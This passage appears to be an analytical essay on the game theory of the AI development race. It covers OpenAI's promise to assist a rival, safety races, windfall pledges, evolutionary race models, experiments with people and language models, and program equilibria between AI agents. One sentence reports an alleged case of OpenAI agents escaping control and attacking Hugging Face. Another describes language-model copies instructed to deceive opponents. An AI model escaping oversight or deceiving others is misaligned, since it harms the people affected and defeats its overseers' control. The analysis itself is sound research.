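These formulas and the numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from any published model. Let V = D = 100, w = 0.3, q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.1.

| Value overlap θ | Competing | Assisting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 53 |
| 0.3 | 20.8 | 17 |

Subtracting one formula from the other shows what the developer trades. By assisting, it gives up a probability (1 − q₁)w of winning safely itself, and each such win would have been worth (1 − θ)V more to it than the rival's. In return, it lowers the probability of disaster by q₁ − q₂, and each disaster avoided is worth θV + D. Assisting is better when

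(q₁ − q₂)(θV + D) > (1 − q₁)w(1 − θ)V.

With these numbers, the two sides are equal at θ ≈ 0.41. The break-even moves a long way when the other numbers change.

| Change | Break-even θ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| The developer's chance of winning rises to 50% | 0.60 |
| Assisting lowers the risk only to 18% | 0.85 |
| A disaster costs 200 | 0.12 |

If assisting does not lower the risk at all, no developer that prefers its own win will step aside. But a developer with less than a 12.5 percent chance of winning should assist even if it gets nothing from the rival's victory, because it has so little to give up. The promise to assist is therefore a small sacrifice for a small laboratory, as OpenAI was in 2018, and a much larger one for a company with a real chance of winning. Altman wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world.

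### How rivalry reduces safety

The example takes the two disaster probabilities as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that derives such a probability from the rivalry. Askell and colleagues took the idea of a race to the bottom from this model.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is enmity, the same measure as hostility in the race Stafford and colleagues describe. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

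The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se, the difference between winning and watching a rival win at safety level s. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so

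se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It rises with μ, because cutting corners matters less when teams differ a lot in capability. The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity e | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
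| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners is worthwhile. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and sometimes every team is weak, so the winner is one that took large risks. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both.

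More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

Enmity is closely related to value overlap. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e in this model, so e = 1 − θ if a disaster is worth nothing. In the step-aside example a disaster costs D, which makes a rival's victory look better by comparison, and the conversion becomes

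e = (1 − θ)V/(V + D).

With V = D, a θ of 0.7 corresponds to an enmity of 0.15, and a θ of 0.3 to an enmity of 0.35. A developer that cares more about a good outcome, whoever achieves it, is therefore more willing to step aside and more careful while racing.

Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging teams to merge, and their model suggests why helping the leader improves safety more than just dropping out. Suppose three developers know that their capabilities are 1.5, 1.3 and 1.25, and enmity (e) is 0.5. The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, or 0.2/0.5 = 40 percent. If the runner-up stops, the lead over the third developer is 0.25, and safety rises to 50 percent. If the runner-up also joins the leader and adds 0.2 to its capability, the lead grows to 0.45 and safety rises to 90 percent. If only the third developer stops, safety stays at 40 percent.

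This case favours assisting because the leader in the model spends its whole advantage on safety. A real leader might instead use the extra engineers to launch sooner. The Charter leaves OpenAI room to prevent this by making its help conditional on how the rival uses it.

### Whether anyone could rely on the promise

OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough to AGI. Its nonprofit appoints the company's directors, but only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit outside the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. Under the agreement with California, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues, but OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as such an issue. If stopping work to help a competitor counts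 as an ordinary business decision, the directors have to weigh the shareholders' interests too. Shareholders can also vote by a two-thirds majority to remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months.

Even well-meaning directors are likely to overrate their own company, because they see its precautions in detail but a rival's only from outside. People also tend to work for the developer they trust most. OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of Google, which led the field at the time. In an email from before the founding, quoted in the coalition's open letter, Altman wrote that he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop AI first.

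A developer can also be wrong about its own safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. These are allegations, but the delay shows that a developer may not know what its own models are doing, let alone a rival's.

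Fairly small errors of this kind can change the decision. Suppose the developer in the example estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent instead of 30, and the risk from competing at 15 percent instead of 20. The break-even θ then rises from 0.41 to 0.79. A developer with a θ of 0.7 would keep competing, sincerely believing that this was best for everyone, even though it should step aside by the correct numbers.

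Investors would object for simpler reasons. *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* (The Fletcher School, 2026) reports that OpenAI was worth more than $500 billion in early 2026 and that Microsoft owned about 27 percent of it. Much of that value depends on future products that OpenAI would no longer sell. For an investor with no stake in the rival, θ is close to zero. An investor that owns part of both companies would lose less. Amazon already had a stake in Anthropic and was in talks to invest in OpenAI at the time. The rival could also pay for the help with its own shares, which would give every OpenAI investor some value overlap. Antitrust authorities would probably examine such a deal closely, because it would remove a major competitor.

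Developers would have some reason not to step aside for a rival. Altman warned in September 2026 against letting any single lab gain outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. The warning is convenient for a company that would rather keep racing, but the risk is real. Helping the leader may prevent an accident and still leave the public dependent on one company. The value overlap between the two developers doesn't account for that dependence unless the helper cares about it.

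The promise might also encourage rivals to race, since the developer that gets close first would win OpenAI's help and lose a competitor. The effect depends on how strictly OpenAI would apply the word "safety-conscious". Suppose its help is worth 50 to a rival, which has a 60 percent chance of getting close first if it rushes and a 40 percent chance if it is careful. If OpenAI would help anyone, rushing has an expected value of 30 and care has an expected value of 20. If OpenAI would always help a careful developer but help a reckless one only half the time, the value of rushing falls to 15 and the value of care stays at 20. The promise therefore rewards care only if a reckless developer expects to fail OpenAI's test more than a third of the time. OpenAI has never published a test, so rivals cannot estimate their chance of failing it, and probably few of them plan around the promise at all.

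The suggested timing also limits the benefit. If OpenAI waits until a rival is more likely than not to succeed within two years, the developers may already have cut back on safety for years to get that far. An earlier trigger would avoid more of the race, but OpenAI would then know less about which rival to help.

### Raising the value of a rival's win

A developer has less to lose by stepping aside if the winner has promised to share its gains. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers commit to donating a large share of any extremely high profits from AI to good causes. The losers don't receive this money, as they would under the side payments and profit-sharing described earlier, so it raises θ only to the extent that they value the causes.

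Suppose the winner pledges to give away half of its gains, and both developers value donated money 60 percent as much as money they keep. In the earlier example with θ = 0.3, a win was worth 100 to the winner and 30 to the loser. With the pledge, it is worth 80 and 45, so the loser's payoff rises from 0.3 to about 0.56 of the winner's. If the risks stay the same, competing is worth 24.4 and assisting 30.5, so the developer that preferred to compete now prefers to step aside. Its expected payoff also rises, from 20.8 without the pledge to 30.5 with it.

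Bova, Müller and Harack add such a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. All the developers keep racing in their version, but the pledge makes the race safer. A runner-up that cares less about winning takes smaller risks to overtake, which lets the leader be more careful.

Bova and colleagues' main example has two firms that will learn each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5 and μ = 2. Without a pledge, the risk of disaster is 23 percent and each firm's expected payoff is about 0.58. If both pledge their whole windfall, neither has a reason to beat the other, so both choose full safety. Each firm's payoff is then the value it places on the donations, so the firms should sign if they value a donated dollar at more than about 58 percent of a dollar they keep.

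When the race is more dangerous, firms don't need to like the causes as much to sign the pledge. With five firms, the same formulas give a cutoff of about 33 percent. At that point, a firm would sign even if it would rather let a rival keep the money than see it donated, because the pledge removes so much risk.

Firms that already know who is ahead need only a smaller pledge. If every firm values donations at 70 percent, a pledge of about 68 percent of the windfall is just enough to make full safety the best choice for the leader that chose 40 percent safety. That leader's expected payoff doubles from 0.4 to about 0.8. A leader so far ahead that it is already fully safe would only lose by signing.

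Bova and colleagues conclude that the pledge is highly credible, because firms that sign early rarely want to abandon it as they learn who is ahead. This conclusion covers the period before anyone wins. After a safe win, the pledge is as hard to enforce as the profit-sharing promise described earlier, and the winner would be better off keeping the money. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm risks signing alone, but this lets a single firm block it.

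OpenAI used to have a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and reserved any profit above the cap for the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. A cap on OpenAI's profits could make a rival more willing to help OpenAI win, but OpenAI would need the same pledge from a rival to become more willing to help that rival.

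## Whether helping rivals survives competition

A windfall pledge, like any other help, does little good if the developers that offer it lose out to those that don't. Helping takes money or staff time, or slows a developer down, so customers and investors may favor companies that don't help. Helpful developers could then shrink or fail, or their managers could start copying less generous rivals. Biologists face a similar puzzle, because natural selection should remove animals that have fewer offspring so that others can have more.

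### Help among relatives and neighbours

The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed the best-known answer in 1964. Suppose a gene makes an animal help another, which costs the helper C offspring and gives the recipient B more. Under Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads if

RB > C,

where R is the relatedness of the two animals. The gene can spread even though the helper loses, because the recipient may carry a copy of it too. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* explains that biologists often measure R against the population average:

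R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄).

Here Q is the probability that helper and recipient share the gene, and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. With B = 3 and C = 1, R must be above one third for the gene to spread. If Q̄ is 0.6, Q must be above about 0.73. An animal that helps at random has an R of zero, so its gene cannot spread, however large the benefit.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, the rule always correctly predicted when altruism would evolve among robots with artificial genes. This was a demanding test because most uses of the rule assume that genes don't interact in the ways these did.

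Companies have no genes, but a company's policies spread when it grows or when others copy them. The counterpart of relatedness (R) is how much more likely the recipient is than an average competitor to have the same policy of helping. R is high for a developer that shares only with other sharers. It is near zero for one that publishes for everyone, so publishing for everyone needs some other advantage to spread as a policy. Value overlap (θ) doesn't provide one, because it can make a sacrifice worthwhile to the developer but doesn't keep the developer in business.

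Many animals stay near their birthplace, so their neighbours tend to be relatives and even indiscriminate help goes mostly to kin. On its own, this would favour altruism, but the same neighbours also compete for food and breeding sites. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that the two effects cancel exactly in the simplest model. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* starts from this result.

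A simple version of the model shows why. Help adds B − C offspring to the neighbourhood. If the number of breeding sites is fixed, the extra offspring displace other animals, some of them the helper's relatives. When each animal has a single parent, this loss works out at R(B − C), so the gene spreads only if

RB − C − R(B − C) > 0.

The terms in B cancel, leaving −(1 − R)C > 0. This condition cannot be met when helping has a cost, however much the help benefits the neighbour.

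Later work looked for conditions in which competition among relatives does not cancel the benefit of helping them. *Population viscosity* finds that altruism does better if animals are more likely to leave crowded places, where their extra offspring would otherwise compete with relatives. *Resource availability and adjustment of social behaviour influence patterns of inequality* treats competition among relatives as a separate cost in Hamilton's rule. This cost depends on the chance that an offspring stays and wins a local breeding site.

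Competition can also favour altruists. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* models non-altruists that harm each other when they meet, each losing d. In one version, the condition for altruism to persist becomes RB > C − d, which can be met with very little relatedness. This could apply to AI developers if careless ones damage each other, for example by stealing each other's models or provoking each other into rushed releases.

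### Competing to be chosen

Unrelated animals also help each other. *Runaway Competition* credits the biologist Robert Trivers with the idea of reciprocal altruism, which is that two animals both benefit from trading favours if they meet repeatedly and each favour helps the receiver more than it harms the giver. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such help isn't really altruistic.

Reputation can reward a helper even if the recipient never returns the favour. *Competitive altruism* (Roberts, 1998) argued that individuals may compete to be more generous than others if they differ in generosity and can choose their partners. *Biological trade and markets* describes this as competing to be the "best Samaritan", since being merely good may not be enough. It also notes that leaving a partner affects that partner much as defecting against it would.

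Barclay (2007) tested the idea experimentally in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes the design. Two people could each donate up to $10, which the experimenters doubled, and a third person then joined one of them for another game. People donated more when the third person could choose a partner than when they were only observed.

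*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* did not find this increase. It suggests that the results may differ because the two experiments rewarded chosen players differently. In Barclay's experiment, a chosen player received new money to play with, while in the later one a chosen player depended on the new partner to send some.

AI developers compete for researchers, business customers and the trust of regulators, all of whom can choose between them. Amodei's race to the top depends on their choices. These groups can reward a developer for help they notice and value, such as published safety tests. They are less likely to reward a quiet warning to a rival, even if the warning prevents more harm.

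### Why the number of competitors matters

Firms that divide a fixed market compete much like neighbouring animals that compete for a fixed number of breeding sites. Suppose two firms each have size 10. If one gives up 1 so that the other gains 3, their sizes become 9 and 13, and the helper's market share falls from 50 to 41 percent. If the other firm then helps in the same way, both reach size 12, but each still has 50 percent of the market.

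Helping a rival can be an alliance against other firms. If three firms each have size 10 and two of them help each other on the same terms, those two each grow to 12, and each one's share rises from 33.3 to 35.3 percent. The third firm stays at 10, while its share falls to 29.4 percent.

The partners can still cheat each other. A firm that accepts help and gives none reaches a size of 13 and a share of 40.6 percent, while its partner falls to 28.1 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the alliance works only if the partners deal with each other repeatedly. The table shows how patient two partners must be to keep cooperating if they care only about market share and each round starts with every firm at size 10.

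| Number of firms | Share if nobody helps | Each partner's share if two firms help each other | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | Impossible below 1 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 35.3% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 20% | 22.2% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 10% | 11.5% | 0.44 |

If the firms cared about their size instead of their share, a discount factor of one third would be enough to sustain help among any number of firms. A developer that thinks only the winner of the race will matter is in effect competing for share. Two front-runners far ahead of everyone else therefore have little to gain by trading capability knowledge, but they can both gain by trading safety knowledge if it prevents an accident that would hurt them both.

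An alliance can make the world safer if careful developers use it to gain ground on a careless one, but careless developers can form alliances too. Three members of the Frontier Model Forum have reportedly formed an alliance against outsiders by working together to catch companies that copy their models.

Outside competition can also make allies more cooperative. Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, found that people contributed more to their own group when it competed with another, and felt more anger and guilt when someone broke the cooperative norm. Rivalry with China might therefore lead American developers to cooperate more with one another while making an agreement that includes Chinese developers harder to reach.

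### An evolutionary model of the AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies which behaviour spreads if developers copy whoever is doing well. In the basic version, two developers race towards a prize B that takes W rounds to reach. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a faster speed s. Each round, the two developers also divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds.

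A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. One that is unsafe half the time has half that risk. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing that round.

Developers can follow three strategies. Some are always safe and some always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe: they start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no inspections, a developer earns these amounts per round before the prize and any setback:

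| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100 developers. A developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly developers respond to it. At β = 0.1, a developer copies an equally successful one half the time and one that earns 10 more about 73 percent of the time. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

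Suppose the prize is near: it is worth 10,000 and takes 100 rounds, or 100 per round at normal speed. The market is then too small to matter much, and the average payoffs per round are roughly these:

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | 150(1 − p) | 75(1 − p) |

Two safe developers split the prize, and each averages 50. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one and finishes sooner, which raises its average payoff. If both are unsafe, each averages 75(1 − p), where p is the probability that an unsafe developer ends up with nothing. Both are therefore better off being safe when 50 > 75(1 − p), or when p is above one third. In general, the threshold is 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one.

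Imitation favours safety only at a much higher risk. Safe developers must do better than unsafe ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe developers, so 50 + 0 must be greater than 225(1 − p). This requires p to be above 78 percent, or 1 − 1/(3s) in general. Between one third and 78 percent, unsafe development spreads even though the developers would all be better off safe. In one set of simulations, the population was unsafe 81 percent of the time with p at 75 percent, and unsafe development almost disappeared at 90 percent.

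Reciprocity doesn't help when the prize is near. A conditionally safe developer is safe in the first round, so an unsafe rival gets half a step ahead. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and wins. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, explains most plainly that the conditional developer can't catch up by retaliating.

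If the same prize takes a million rounds, it adds only 0.01 per round, and being exploited once costs almost nothing. A conditionally safe developer then earns 2 per round against an unsafe rival and 1 against another conditional developer. The formulas in the earlier version give these thresholds:

| Strategy competing with "always unsafe" | Setback risk needed if the prize is near | Setback risk needed if it is distant, without inspections |
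|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 78% | 64% |
| Conditionally safe | 78% | 25% |

The 25 percent threshold is too favourable to reciprocity. In the formulas, a conditionally safe developer has no risk of a setback against an unsafe rival, even though it acts unsafely in every round after the first. If it had the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50 percent. Inspections make more difference. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe rounds and the prize is distant, the always-safe strategy spreads at any level of risk.

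More competitors make safety harder to sustain when the prize is near, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the others. With five developers, safety spreads only if the risk is above 94 percent, although all five would be better off if everyone were safe once it exceeds one third. Two firms can form an alliance more easily in a larger field, even though restraint across the whole industry is harder.

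Han and colleagues warn against regulating safety where the developers do better by taking risks, and even suggest encouraging risk in some slow races. They reach this advice because they measure welfare only by the developers' payoffs. They also tested setbacks that hurt all the developers in a race, but not harm to people outside it. Counting that harm could reverse the advice.

The model also implies that beliefs about timing affect safety. According to the earlier version, advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions.

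### The race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han turned the model into an experiment. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each player represented a company and could see both sides' progress, earnings and previous choices. The payoffs per round were the same as in the first table for Han's model, and the winner received a prize of 100 units, worth £2. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

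Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner who had been unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

The table compares people's choices from the second round onwards with the predictions of an evolutionary model in which players strongly tend to copy more successful players. The prediction figures appear in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The last two columns give a player's expected earnings.

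| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices predicted | Earnings if both are always safe | Earnings if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 99.2% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 98.0% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 1.9% | 59 | 6.8 |

People took only slightly fewer risks when the maximum rose from 10 to 60 percent, and no fewer when it rose to 90. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would take fewer risks at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's attitudes to risk in a separate gamble would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. They added the 10 percent condition later.

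The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe move as after a safe one, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would also produce this pattern. With a separate baseline for each pair, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in a comparable model without one, and no longer clearly different from zero (p = 0.057).

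The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For a player who had just been unsafe, being ahead slightly raised the odds of another unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as exploratory and warn against reading them as causal.

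The paper's evolutionary model adds a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. It easily beats a player who is always safe, because it takes one risk, gains half a step and then plays safe to the end. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, it has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and its expected payoff is about 99, whereas two safe players get 59 each. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

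At maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, the equilibrium strategies are to always be unsafe and to start unsafe. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the opponent. A player who does this against an unsafe opponent stays half a step behind and never faces the setback, so losing is safer than winning. Losing would not be safer if the disaster hit everyone.

The model matches people's choices best when its players often change strategy at random and imitate each other very weakly. At the best-fitting β of 0.01, a player would copy someone who earned 50 more only 62 percent of the time. The fitted model reproduces the small differences between conditions largely because it makes behaviour close to random, so the fit is weak evidence that people learn as the theory describes.

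### The race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven AI models in the race: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three small Gemini models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played against copies of itself. The players chose their moves at the same time, and software kept the score. Some races had three to five players, who divided each round's market in proportion to their speeds.

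In the first five rounds of the two-player races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 percent of the time, Sonnet 22 percent, Opus 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People were unsafe 56 percent of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's rate. These figures are averages, and the underlying behavior varied widely.

An algorithm sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe ones. Every Opus sequence fell into one of two patterns, each of which began with both players being safe.

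The models also reacted to different things. The most useful predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move for people and Sonnet, and the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano. As the maximum risk rose from its lowest level to its highest, Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe choices fell from 100 percent to 54 percent. Opus was almost always unsafe at the lowest level and almost never at the highest, a much sharper response than people showed.

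Only the two OpenAI models played in larger groups. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. The number of players had no consistent effect, though the experiment could not isolate its effect because larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions. Each combination of model, group size and risk had only ten races.

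Instructions had a much larger effect. The researchers gave the models six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's average share of unsafe choices in this game may therefore reflect its instructions more than any settled disposition.

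It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but the test did not cover the seven models in the comparison. *Humans Are More Diverse* therefore limits its conclusions to the models and instructions it tested.

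### What this implies for real developers

Unlike the players in these experiments, companies can talk, hire inspectors, sign contracts and ask a government to enforce a rule. They also have far more than £2 at stake, which could make them either more careful or more determined to win. The tendency to match a rival's unsafe move is the result most likely to carry over, since companies also watch each other closely, but the experiment gives little idea of how strong it would be.

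Evolutionary models describe large populations better than they describe a few companies that plan ahead, because managers can choose a strategy without first watching many races end. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sustain pacing because each foresees that cheating will bring back the race. But foresight can also undermine cooperation, since managers who expect to be overtaken can cut safety before a rival passes them.

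Chance matters more when there are few players. In the imitation model, a new strategy that has no effect on payoffs still spreads from one player to the whole population with probability 1/Z, where Z is the number of players. This is 1 percent among 100 players but 20 percent among five. One prominent developer's safety practice or bad habit could therefore become standard before anyone knows whether it benefits those who adopt it.

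Large developers are also hard to replace quickly. Suppose two equal companies would each double in size every year, but helping rivals reduces one company's annual growth from 100 to 99 percent. After five years, that company has 49.4 percent of their combined size. If helping reduces its growth to 90 percent, its share falls to 43.6 percent. Competition is therefore unlikely to drive out a developer for sharing test results or warning about attacks, at least before the race is over. A developer that slows down while its rivals do not loses much more ground, and a short delay could decide a close race.

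A company can drop a policy of helping rivals long before it goes out of business. Directors can replace a chief executive, investors can insist on faster growth, and researchers who favoured the policy can leave. OpenAI has grown enormously since 2018, but its promise to assist a rival now looks doubtful.

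## Cooperation between AI systems built by rivals

A company's managers can withdraw a promise to help a rival, but software can make such a promise more reliable. If two programs can read each other's code before they act, each can be written to help only if the other will help in return, and neither owner can back out once the programs are running. Two programs can also be nearly identical, which two companies never are, so what one program does can be a good guide to what the other will do.

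These differences matter more as AI agents acting for different users set prices against each other, try to book the same appointments and share the same computers. The payoffs in these games go to the users, not to the companies that built the models.

### A program that cooperates with its copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two people who each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program can read the other's text. Suppose both people submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

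If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2 under the payoffs in the first table (t = 3, r = 2, p = 1, s = 0). If B submits anything else, the texts differ and A's program defects. B then gets 1 if its program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so B cannot gain by switching, and neither can A. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. It doesn't require repeated rounds or patient players, because A's program punishes B in the same round. But both players must trust whoever runs the programs to run the same code that each side read.

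Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves that suitable programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if its opponents tried to minimize its payoff, and some of those outcomes greatly favor one player.

The copy-checking program is also fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. Two versions that differ by one space would defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a version written in C++ and one written in Python would do the same. Rival developers write their own code, so their programs are among the least likely to match.

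### Cooperation based on a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replace the comparison of texts with a proof about behaviour. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

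Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Let A be the statement that the first one cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. The first cooperates if it can prove B, and the second if it can prove A. If "A and B" were provable, both searches would therefore succeed, and "A and B" would be true. The proof system can verify this reasoning from the code of the two programs. A result in logic called Löb's theorem then applies: if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. So "A and B" is provable, both programs find the proof they need, and both cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

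FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though its owner would earn more if it defected. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. So an agent that helps everyone would cost its user money once agents like PrudentBot were common.

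A real program can only search for proofs up to some maximum length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of how such limited programs behave. The limited FairBot still cooperates with its copy if the maximum is large enough. Two copies of a program with the more generous rule "cooperate unless I can prove that the other will defect" both defect, and when such a program meets the limited FairBot, it cooperates while FairBot defects.

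Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds spread. When the programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. This result assumes one answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, which affects two of the pairings. Under the other answer, about 96 percent of populations reach full cooperation. The result also depends on the choice of the eight starting programs.

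A program can simulate the other program instead of proving things about it, but two programs that simulate each other would never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that avoids this problem. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε steps on average. The last simulated program cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both copies cooperate.

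A player who submits a constant defector against this program gets t with probability ε and p otherwise. That is no better than cooperating if εt + (1 − ε)p ≤ r, which rearranges to

1 − ε ≥ (t − r)/(t − p).

This is the condition for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 1 − ε in place of the discount factor δ. The simulated rounds sustain cooperation here, as future rounds do between companies. With the same payoffs as before, ε can be as high as one half.

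### Language models that read and write programs

Developers keep the inner workings of their models secret, and a proof about a system with billions of numerical weights would be very hard to find. Two agents can avoid both problems if each writes a short program to make its decision and shows the other that program instead of the model. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests that a language model can also replace the proof search by reading the other side's program and judging what it means.

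Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time without the programs' descriptive names, and 84 percent of the time when every name in the code was a random string. This accuracy is good but well short of a proof, and a rival could look for programs that the model misjudges. Newer models would probably do better.

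Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous code. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not score much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, either honest cooperators or deceivers could take over the population when the game was the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers always won. The programs inspected each other's code mainly at the start. After that, the models mostly adapted to what the opponent had done, much as companies do.

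### Cooperation between similar agents

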